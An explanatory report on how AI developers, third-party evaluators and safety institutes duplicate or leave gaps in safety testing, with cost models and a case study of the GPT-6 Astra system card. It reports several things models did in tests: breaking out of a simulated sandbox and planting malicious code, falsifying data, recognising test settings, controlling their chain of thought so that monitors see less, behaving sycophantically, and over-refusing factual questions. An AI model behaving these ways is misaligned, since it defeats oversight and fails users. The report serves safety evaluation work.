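# Avoiding duplicated safety work among AI developers, evaluators and institutes

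## What counts as duplicated safety work?

AI safety work means finding and reducing the ways advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Much of this work is testing. Companies test the models they build, outside organisations test some of those models again, and several governments run institutes that also test models. Work is duplicated when two or more of these bodies produce substantially the same information or result. Duplication uses money, expert time and access to models that could have gone to a test nobody has run. Some repetition is still worthwhile because a first result can be wrong.

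### Who does the testing, and what a test costs

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models and usually run the first tests on them. A third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, is an organisation other than the developer that tests an AI system or a developer's practices. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, whatever their official names (the British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025). Funders determine which of the more expensive tests are run. They include Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announces a laboratory study that the two are funding jointly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as resting on companies' voluntary work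 with outside evaluators.

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do, or how well its safeguards hold. The simplest is a set of questions with an answer key. In others, testers give the system a computer and a long task, experts try to talk it into breaking its rules, or testers compare people who have the AI with people who have only a search engine. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish between developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting the result. Getting access to the model is a separate task.

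To build a test, evaluators start with a theory of how harm could come about. They then write the tasks and the marking scheme, and measure how well people do on the same tasks. UK AISI does nearly all of this before it receives a model, and even drafts the report, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It wants a version of the model without the trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and regular talks with the company's own testers. Once it has the model, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Expert attacks and studies with human participants can take several weeks.

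The cost of running tests varies enormously. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs AI agents on standard tests, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating everything eight times, enough to show how reliable the agents are, would cost about $320,000 in total. Interpreting the results takes little computing but a lot of judgement. A score of 40% means very little until somebody has measured what a novice or an expert scores, and Thurnherr and colleagues add that interpreting a score accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed.

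### Three companies, one biology question

Suppose three companies each build a test of whether their model would help a novice with dangerous biology. A trial from the summer of 2025 shows what such a test can involve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four people with AI and five without it finished the core sequence, which was not a significant difference, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

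The internet-only group does not depend on which company's model is being tested. If each of the three companies ran a trial of this size, they would recruit three such groups when one might be enough. Together the trials would need six groups of about 76 people, or 456 in all, compared with 304 if the companies shared one internet-only group. The extra groups would be duplicated work, as would producing three versions of the task list, pass marks and scoring procedure. The three groups using AI would not be duplicates, because company A's model may help novices where company B's does not, and testing B's model cannot show whether A's does.

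Hong and colleagues went further and gave a single group of participants access to all three companies' models, which they could switch between. This design needs only 153 people, but it measures what a novice gains from having the leading models together and can't separate the effect of each company's models. The result also becomes outdated as new models are released, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out during the trial.

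Question sets divide in the same way. Virology experts developed and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical laboratory problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares one developer's model, on the 107 questions that need no images, with a score of 21.1% for human experts. Any number of developers can use the questions and the expert score, but each still has to collect its own model's answers. Some tests are harder to reuse because testers must tune their prompts to each model, which means repeating part of the building work. Running a test becomes duplication when several parties run it on the same model, a practice that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* criticizes.

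A shared comparison group does have a drawback. Only five of the 76 people finished, so if three more had finished by luck, the results for all three companies would have shifted in the same direction. That is one reason for replication, which means deliberately repeating a test to find out whether the first result was right. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessors who re-run a developer's tests, most often where a result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. It distinguishes this from checking the same claim by another method and from lending the developer extra staff. In the biology example, a fourth team that runs company A's protocol again on A's model is replicating. Its laboratory work looks the same as duplication, but the team knows the first result and is looking for a disagreement. Two companies that unknowingly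 run the same test can get some of the benefit of replication if somebody later compares their results.

Overprovision means putting more total effort into a task than the extra benefit justifies, and a single organisation can do it alone. A company that puts an obviously weak model through an eight-week laboratory trial overprovides even if no one else has run one. To avoid this, UK AISI starts with quick automated tests and runs slower ones only when the quick ones find something worrying. Duplication can also occur when total effort is too low. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* identifies talent, more than cost, as the main barrier to further trials, and calls for pilots of harder trials that measure how much AI helps experts. If three companies hire the same few people to run overlapping novice trials, each could end up with its own comparison group while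 no one runs an expert trial.

Two studies can look alike from their titles without yielding "substantially the same" information. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) appeared in the same month as Hong and colleagues' laboratory study. In it, ten novices from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds worked on biology problems on a screen, including the Virology Capabilities Test. A funder skimming the titles might have mistakenly cut one of the two. The studies yield different information because results on a screen are a poor guide to results at the bench. As METR (2026) recalls, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet novices who had o3 and its successors in a real laboratory did not finish significantly more often than novices without them.

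### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys, including those who did not help provide it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the term to the safety of AI systems. If one company's work prevents a disaster, its rivals escape the disaster too. A single test result, however, is a public good only once its owner publishes it. Free-riding is contributing less because others will provide the benefit. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), developers are tempted to free-ride because each benefits when the others invest in safety and would rather leave the expense to them.

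The economist Hal Varian has a compact model of this. In Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, organisation $i$ puts in effort $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit, and gains $v_i$ if the system works. The system works with probability $P(F)$, where $F$ is whatever the separate efforts amount to together. The organisation's own payoff is

$$v_i P(F) - c_i x_i$$

whereas two organisations taken together get

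$$(v_1 + v_2) P(F) - c_1 x_1 - c_2 x_2.$$

In an invented example, two companies rely on the same safeguard, which has a dangerous flaw. Each unit of work costs 1 and halves the chance that the flaw stays hidden, and each company values finding it at 10. The first unit is then worth 5 to a company, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. Once three units are done, no matter who does them, neither company has reason to do a fourth. But the fourth is worth 1.25 to the two companies combined, and a fifth only about 0.6, so they should do four units in total and free-riding leaves them one short. If one company valued finding the flaw at 20, it would do all four units and the other would do none. This matches Varian's general result for cases where efforts add up, in which the organisation with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

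Suppose neither company knows what the other is doing, and each does three units. If all six units are different, the last two are overprovision. If both companies do the same three, they have done six units of work but have the benefit of only three, and still lack the fourth. That outcome cannot occur in Varian's equilibria, because each organisation responds correctly to what the other is doing.

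### Four ways in which separate efforts combine

This section has so far assumed that efforts add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared that case with two others, and Varian illustrates all three with a city's defences. In the first, a wall is as strong as the sum of its builders' work ($F = x_1 + x_2$). In the second, the weakest-link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point ($F = \min(x_1, x_2)$). In the third, the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters ($F = \max(x_1, x_2)$). Real systems are often mixtures of these cases.

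When experts try to get round a model's safeguards, one team's attempts mostly add to another's, because each new scenario tests something that hasn't been tried. UK AISI usually tests each scenario only once, since the work takes so much human effort. Effort is wasted when further attempts hardly ever find anything new, or when two teams happen to choose the same scenarios.

Writing a set of virology questions is more like a best-shot problem. If three sets cover the same ground, sensible testers use the best one, and nearly all the work on the other two is wasted, even if it was good. Nobody knows in advance whose set will be best, so a second attempt is partly insurance, but a third or fourth is harder to defend.

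Protection against misuse depends on the least careful company, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can go to whichever capable model refuses least. Kovenock and Roberson recall Hirshleifer's image of a circular island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dike, and the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected from floods. If one company spends more on safeguards than the least careful company, the extra spending stops people who do not shop around, but not a determined person who does. Each company has to install its own safeguards because they do not protect other companies' models. This repeated installation is not duplication, though it may be duplication for each company to invent the same safeguards separately.

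Varian's list lacks a fourth case, the threshold good, which appears only once total contributions reach a fixed amount. The laboratory trial is roughly a threshold good. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 150 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they had assumed, a rise in the success rate from about 19% to 40%. Three companies with 50 volunteers each would probably have produced three inconclusive trials. Effort is wasted if the total falls short of the threshold, and so is any effort added after the good has been provided. The threshold can also be higher than expected. So few people finished the tasks that even 153 participants gave only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial fits the definition only roughly because statistical power rises gradually, and three small trials could be combined if their protocols matched.

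The temptation to free-ride differs between these cases too. In the weakest-link case, nobody can make up for a shirker, so the shirker also suffers. In the best-shot case, one good contribution lets everybody else stop. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free-riding with a weakest link and the most with a best shot, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. The number of organisations working on the same subject is therefore a poor measure of waste, since three companies building safeguards may be too few, while one group writing virology questions is probably enough.

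### Sharing the safety goal, or every goal

A common goal is an outcome that every organisation in a group values, whoever brings it about. Safety can be a common goal of developers, evaluators, institutes and funders even if each has other goals too. Companies that want safety also compete for customers and investors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that even companies that intend to put safety first face pressure from shareholders to cut corners, and the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviews on the subject largely agree that competition undermines precautions. A company might be glad if a rival tested its own models thoroughly, yet not want to share the test questions that the company's staff spent a year writing.

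In Varian's terms, organisations that share every goal would each maximise the joint payoff, counting the other's benefits and costs as their own. This would end free-riding but not duplication. If two branches of one charity were looking for the flaw in the numerical example, each unaware of the other, they would each do four units of work, quite possibly the same four. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a similar split among AI firms. Self-interested firms free-ride, but purely altruistic ones would still face the "unilateralist's curse": the more well-meaning agents act separately on imperfect knowledge, the more likely one of them is to do harm by mistake. A telephone call would be enough to stop the charity's branches from duplicating work, but competing companies may know exactly what the others are building and still have commercial reasons to build their own.

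## How much safety work is duplicated today?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety work, so nobody knows how much of it repeats work done elsewhere. The nearest substitute is the system card, a report a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. System cards usually name the tests and some of the outside testers, so comparing several cards shows which tests recur. They rarely give costs, and they leave out nearly all the research that never became a test.

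The cards show a lot of overlap between tests but contain little evidence that it is wasteful, although a card would be a poor place to find waste even if there were a lot of it. They also show that no named outsider tested some important risks and that some testers ran out of time. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that missing tests are a bigger problem than repeated ones.

### Who tests what

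OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one model, released in September 2026. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger thresholds in its safety framework. The table compares the tests of Astra with work on other leading models. The last column draws on the cards for three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and the earlier GPT-5.5, and on Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025.

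| Risk area | Company's own tests of GPT-6 Astra | Outside testers of Astra | Work on other leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, four of biological design | SecureBio | Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Pro: company assessments |
| Chemical weapons | None separate; the biology tests stand in | None named | Claude Opus 5: company rating, joint with biology |
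| Cyberattacks | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench, two in-house tests, attacks on real software | Irregular | Claude Opus 5: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench and others, plus UK AISI. GPT-5.5: Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| AI self-improvement | Five tests of research and engineering | None named | Claude Mythos 5: METR. GPT-5.5: four company tests, no outside tester listed |
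| Alignment (whether the model acts as intended) | Tests of obeying limits and of honesty; 54,218 simulated coding tasks | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6: UK AISI, Apollo Research, Andon Labs |
| Evading oversight | Tests of hidden reasoning, sabotage and deliberate underperformance | UK AISI | GPT-5.5: Apollo Research, on deliberate underperformance |
| Getting round safeguards | Automated attacks, fixed and adaptive | Four unnamed firms, SecureBio, Gray Swan | GPT-5.5: UK AISI, which could not check the final version |
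| Harmful manipulation | None under that heading | None named | Gemini 3 Pro: company assessment |

"None named" allows for the possibility that somebody tested without being mentioned. OpenAI also tested how Astra handles medical questions, self-harm and users under 18, and names no outside tester for any of these.

Outside testers concentrate on some risks more than others. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists three outside bodies that tested cyber capability: Irregular, a security company; CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre; and UK AISI. It lists none for AI self-improvement, the model's ability to speed up AI research. Astra's card also lists none for self-improvement. Yet the skill to test for it exists outside the companies, since METR had tested Mythos 5 for self-improvement a few months earlier. Anthropic reports that METR's results fitted its own view that the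 model was still well below its human engineers.

Chemical weapons are a different sort of gap in testing. OpenAI concentrates on biology because it thinks biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biology results as indicators for chemistry too. Greater severity is a good reason to test biology first, but it does not make a virology score informative about nerve agents.

Some testers appear more than once in the table, but this is mostly harmless. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, both tested Astra for alignment, and Anthropic lists both among the outside testers of Claude Opus 4.6. A tester that already has a suite of scenarios can reuse it on another company's model, as UK AISI did for part of its work on Astra.

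Most of the recurring tests are also not duplicated work, because the models being tested differ. OpenAI and Anthropic both used ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Irregular ran CyScenarioBench on Astra, and Anthropic added that test to its own list for Opus 5. Sharing tests in this way is one way to reduce duplication.

A shared test can become less useful over time, though. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects this was partly because the model had memorized old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and got in through a different one that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI then built a private version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Other companies will presumably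 need a new version too, and if each builds its own, they will duplicate the work that the public test had saved them.

### When two testers examine the same model

The clearest example in Astra's card of a test run twice on the same model is in virology. OpenAI ran Astra on 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and SecureBio ran its own Virology Capabilities Test on Astra. The two are almost certainly the same test, though perhaps in different versions, since the set described earlier has 279 questions.

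The two scores are close once refusals are treated the same way. OpenAI reports 55.8%, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as correct, while SecureBio reports 57.8% after leaving refusals out. If OpenAI's lower figure counts refusals as wrong, Astra refused about 7% of the questions, and leaving those out gives a score of about 60%. With a few hundred questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. Both results are far above 31%, the expert score OpenAI uses as its warning line, so the second run confirmed the first and could hardly have changed the decision.

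If SecureBio ran the questions to check OpenAI's results, that would count as replication rather than waste, but the card gives no reason. At worst the waste was small, because multiple-choice questions are among the cheapest tests to run. SecureBio also gave Astra at least seven other tests that OpenAI does not report running itself, including one on evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

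In another case, OpenAI and an outsider studied the same risk with different tests, and the results are more interesting. OpenAI tested whether Astra would break into off-limits systems by giving it very hard hacking problems with a second, forbidden target nearby. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, while Astra never did.

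UK AISI asked nearly the same question with a simulated hacking task in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. This time Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its actions included slipping malicious code into an outside software project. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so UK AISI is unsure how far the result carries over to real systems. Still, skipping this test as a duplicate of OpenAI's would have left only OpenAI's reassuring result of zero.

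A developer's own tests sometimes find more serious risks than an outside evaluator's. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and much longer runs, and within 12 hours it had a working attack on a hardened operating-system kernel. An attack on a widely used browser took 29 hours against a weaker build and another 12 hours against the official release. If OpenAI had left cyber testing to Irregular, it would have had a weaker case for the Critical rating and the stronger safeguards that go with it.

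Results on refusing dangerous biology requests differ in a similar way. In OpenAI's tests, the model gave safe responses to 99.8% of the most severe prompts and 97.0% of "dual-use" prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. SecureBio found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both results can be right, because the prompts differ and an answer that is not a refusal may still be fairly harmless. But a reader who had only OpenAI's numbers would probably think the safeguards were stricter than SecureBio found them to be.

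One pair of evaluations comes close to replication by another method. OpenAI and UK AISI both measured how well Astra can control its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers and that overseers read for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, when comparing passages of similar length. UK AISI found 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The rates differ considerably, but both organisations found that Astra had more control than Sol. This result is awkward for the developer, and it is more credible because a government institute reached it too.

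Of these five pairs, only the virology questions look like plain duplication. Five pairs from one card are a small sample, and OpenAI chose what to publish. The remaining overlap is impossible to judge from outside. Four unnamed firms searched for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI has not published what each firm tried. If they tried different attacks, their results are considerably better evidence than one firm could have supplied, but if they all worked through the same list, three of them added little.

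### Research that stays inside companies

Most duplication arguably happens in unpublished research, which is less visible than testing. Companies withhold much of their safety research because publishing it could help a rival, embarrass the company or inform an attacker. A second company with the same problem then cannot know that the first has solved it, or which approaches failed. Not knowing about the failures may be worse, since people are least likely to write those up. The second company pays for the same experiments and may fail in the same way.

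OpenAI, for example, is investigating why its model Astra became so good at controlling its chain of thought. It is fairly confident that grading the reasoning directly during training did not cause this, and quite confident that a change in the model's architecture did not either. It has also found that this control increased along with the model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning down. Any developer whose next model shows the same trend will have to run its own experiments unless it has access to OpenAI's.

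Some of this work takes a lot of computing. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. A rival could reuse the method, and developing it takes much of the researchers' time. But the rival could not simply copy the results, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another.

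The usual reply is that developers can share results without publishing them. A company's lawyers may let it show a result to a few other developers even if they would never approve a public paper. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement on sharing safety information, though its full text is not public. OpenAI withholds the details of its three main scenarios for a biological or chemical attack because they might help an attacker, but it showed them to selected outsiders for comment. OpenAI also found that the grading program of SEC-bench Pro could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used. It wrote a better method and reported it to the test's maintainer, so later users may not have to fix the problem themselves.

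That reply doesn't show that developers share enough. The "selected outsiders" who saw the attack scenarios may not have included any rival developers, and nobody outside the Forum can check whether its members tell each other about failed experiments. Because this sharing is private, outsiders also can't see how much work is repeated or how much repetition the sharing prevents.

Secrecy sometimes has a purpose. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon and have never published them. If they did, other companies could use the questions, but the questions could also leak into training data, and a high score might then show only that a model had seen the answers. A second company that writes its own secret set duplicates the work, but neither company could rely on a public set for long.

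There seems to be no documented example, with the companies named and the cost given, of two AI companies finding out that they had done the same safety research. Because AI companies publish so little, this is weak evidence that such cases are rare, but it does mean that any figure for hidden duplication is a guess.

### Too few testers, and too little time

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of the outside testers in the table specialise: SecureBio in biology, Irregular in cyberattacks, Apollo Research in deception and sabotage, and Gray Swan in automated attacks, including instructions hidden in web pages and documents. UK AISI is the main generalist. Because each speciality has so few organisations, two of them are less likely to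 duplicate each other's work, but there may be nobody to step in when one runs short of time.

Independent evaluators often run short of time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, and SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to the companies having "all the bargaining power", and wants laws that require outside tests and set how extensive they must be.

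Short access leaves gaps even where the table names a tester. Apollo Research had three days with Astra. The model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Because of this and the short access, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. UK AISI could not complete its tests of whether overseers can monitor Astra during long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI also could not check whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they did.

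Some gaps do not show up in a table of model tests. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should examine whole companies: how well they protect a model from theft, how they use it internally before release, and how they make decisions about safety. They report that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. Where an assessor does get deeper access, the company can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. OpenAI, for instance, says it encrypts Astra's files and isolates its research networks, but names no outsider who checked either measure. Brundage and colleagues want many more auditors quickly, and want organisations to form consortia where one alone lacks the expertise.

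For tests by outsiders, these gaps seem to be a bigger problem than the visible duplication. Astra's biology tests allow a rough comparison. Suppose SecureBio spent one of its four days re-running the virology questions, which is surely too high an estimate. Cutting that work would have freed one day for something new, but SecureBio was sixteen days short when measured against AEF-1. Nobody has compared gaps and duplication across the whole field, though, and counting research inside the companies could make duplication the bigger problem.

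It is harder to show that duplication causes the gaps. SecureBio's testing of Astra was limited by the number of days OpenAI allowed, and nothing published suggests that METR was absent from Astra's self-improvement tests because it was repeating someone else's work. Better coordination would help directly if evaluators' staff were the main limit. But where a company decides who gets access and for how long, evaluators could divide the work perfectly and still leave the same tests undone.

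## When is a second evaluation worth its cost?

A second evaluation of the same model is worth paying for if it is likely enough to find an important flaw that the first one missed. That depends on how often a single evaluator misses a flaw and whether the second evaluator tends to miss the same ones.

### What another test adds

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each evaluator finds it with probability $d$, regardless of what the others find. Then $n$ evaluators all miss it with probability $(1-d)^n$. If $d = 0.6$, one evaluator misses the flaw 40% of the time, two both miss it 16% of the time, and three all miss it 6.4% of the time. So the second evaluator adds 24 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, and the third adds only 9.6. In general, the $n$th evaluator adds $d(1-d)^{n-1}$.

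It makes sense to run another test as long as the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. If $p$ is the probability that the flaw exists, $H$ the harm it would do if nobody found it, and $c$ the cost of a test, then test number $n$ is worth running when

$$pH \, d(1-d)^{n-1} > c.$$

In an invented example, there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would do $50 million of damage, so the expected harm is $5 million, and each test costs $200,000. The first test prevents $3 million of expected harm, the second $1.2 million, the third $480,000 and the fourth $192,000. The evaluators should stop after three tests because the fourth costs more than the harm it prevents. This assumes that the developer fixes every flaw it hears about before the flaw does damage. A test prevents no harm, however accurate it is, if its result could not change anybody's decision. SecureBio's second run of the virology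 questions on Astra was close to being such a test.

When evaluators are short of time rather than money, a second test of one risk takes time from a first test of another. Suppose two risks are equally serious, and evaluators have tested one of them once and the other not at all. If a test has a probability $d = 0.6$ of finding a flaw that is there, a first test of the untested risk has a 60% chance of finding one, while a second test of the other risk adds only 24 percentage points to the chance of detection. The second test would be the better choice only if its risk were more than $1/(1-d)$ times as serious, which here is 2.5 times. If $d$ is only 0.2, the factor falls to 1.25. Other things being equal, evaluators should therefore repeat unreliable tests before reliable ones. It is probably more useful to repeat an expert's open-ended search for dangerous behaviour than a fixed set of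 questions.

### When evaluators miss the same things

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that evaluators miss flaws independently. Two teams that use the same prompts and the same grading program tend to overlook the same flaws. Suppose the evaluators share a method that cannot detect a quarter of flaws, and each finds 80% of the rest. Each evaluator still finds 60% of all flaws, as before, but further tests are worth much less.

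| Number of tests | Missed, if misses are independent | Points added by the last test | Missed, with a shared blind spot | Points added by the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60 | 40% | 60 |
| 2 | 16% | 24 | 28% | 12 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 9.6 | 25.6% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 3.8 | 25.1% | 0.5 |

With a shared blind spot, no number of tests gets the misses below 25%. For two evaluators there is a simple formula. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the second test adds

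$$d(1-d)(1-\rho).$$

In the table, $\rho$ is 0.5, so the second test is worth half as much as it would be if the misses were independent. In the example with money, the third test would prevent only $120,000 of expected harm and would no longer be worth its $200,000 cost.

A third evaluator could add much more by using a different method. Suppose it finds only 20% of flaws, but is as likely to find those in the blind spot as any others. It would find a fifth of the 28% of flaws that the first two evaluators missed, adding 5.6 percentage points. A third team using the old method, which finds 60% of flaws on its own, would add 2.4. A mediocre test with a new method can therefore be better value than a good test with the old one.

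Tests run by separate organisations can miss the same problems more often than chance would predict. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran every version on a million test inputs. Individual versions rarely failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone. This is presumably true for AI evaluators too, and using the same AI model to conduct or grade their tests gives them another reason to miss the same things.

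### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two evaluators' findings can help estimate how many flaws they both missed. The technique is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose evaluator A finds 30 flaws and evaluator B finds 24, and 18 flaws are on both lists. B has found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the flaws in the model, its 24 are 60% of the total, so the total is

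$$\frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40.$$

Together the evaluators know of $30 + 24 - 18 = 36$ flaws, so about four remain. A third evaluator as good as B could expect to find two or three of them, and the developer can compare the harm those might do with the price of a third test. The 18 flaws that B found again were useful because they made this estimate possible.

Correlation between the evaluators makes the estimate too low. B may have found 60% of the flaws A found because those were the easy ones. B would then have found less than 60% of the flaws A missed, so dividing B's 24 flaws by 60% would give too small a total. In an extreme case, the model has another 20 flaws that neither evaluator's method can detect. A and B would produce the same lists and the same estimate of 40, but the true total would be 60, with 24 flaws still unfound. When evaluators work in similar ways, it's safer to treat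 40 as a minimum. If they agree beforehand to look in different places, the estimate will be too high because their findings will overlap less.

Capture-recapture also needs reasonably long lists of findings, so it can't be used for the four firms that found no serious jailbreaks in Astra. An alternative is to estimate $d$ directly by planting known flaws in a practice model and counting how many a team finds. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so this could make the evaluators look better than they are.

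### How often independent testers find the same flaws

No published study seems to have compared the flaws that several outside evaluators found in the same AI model. The closest evidence comes from software, and it suggests that testers' findings overlap surprisingly little.

In *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (Molich, Ede and colleagues, 2004), professional teams from nine organisations separately tested the Hotmail website for features that would confuse users, each in its own way. They found 310 different problems, of which 232 (75%) appeared in only one team's report. Only two problems appeared in six or more reports. The teams had chosen different tasks for their test users, but this explains little of the disagreement, because even on the tasks that most teams used, about 70% of the findings came from only one team.

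In a later round, 17 teams examined a New York hotel's website. Molich and Dumas (2008), in *Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE-4)*, count 340 different issues, 205 of which were each reported by only one team. They rate 61 of those 205 as serious or critical, so trivial issues don't fully explain the low overlap.

These numbers are far from what $d = 0.6$ would produce. If nine independent teams each had a 60% chance of finding any given problem, fewer than 1% of problems would appear in just one report. A rate of 75% implies a $d$ of about 0.07, if every problem is equally easy to find, and would mean that all nine teams together missed more than half of the problems. This estimate is crude because problems differ in difficulty, some unique findings were probably false alarms, and two teams can describe the same problem so differently that nobody matches their reports. Still, the Hotmail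 study suggests that a second team's work would not have been mostly wasted.

Security researchers have studied a similar question, which is how often different people independently find the same vulnerability, a flaw that lets attackers into software. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other widely used software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 attacks on vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection each year. This figure is lower partly because it leaves out anyone who found a vulnerability and did not disclose it.

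Neither study shows how often two evaluators would overlap if they examined the same thing. Vulnerability hunters choose their own targets, and many who failed to rediscover a flaw had never looked at that piece of code. Evaluators who are given the same AI model, list of risks and few days to work will probably overlap more. The usability studies are the better comparison, though testing whether a website is confusing is very different from testing whether a model might help someone make a weapon.

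### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Each company chose its own tests, whereas in joint testing organisations plan a single evaluation together. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its own half the same day. Both companies tested the same six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Each relaxed some of the safety filters that normally surround its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

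Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. The auditor invented situations from 250 starting instructions and talked to each model in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another Claude model then scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In some cases Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 came to encourage a user who appeared to be delusional.

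OpenAI tested whether the models put operators' instructions ahead of users' requests, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts or deceived. The Claude models were very good at following operators' instructions, and both matched o3's perfect score on one test of guarding a password. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and were particularly weak when a harmful request was rephrased as a question about the past. They refused to answer as much as 70% of factual questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

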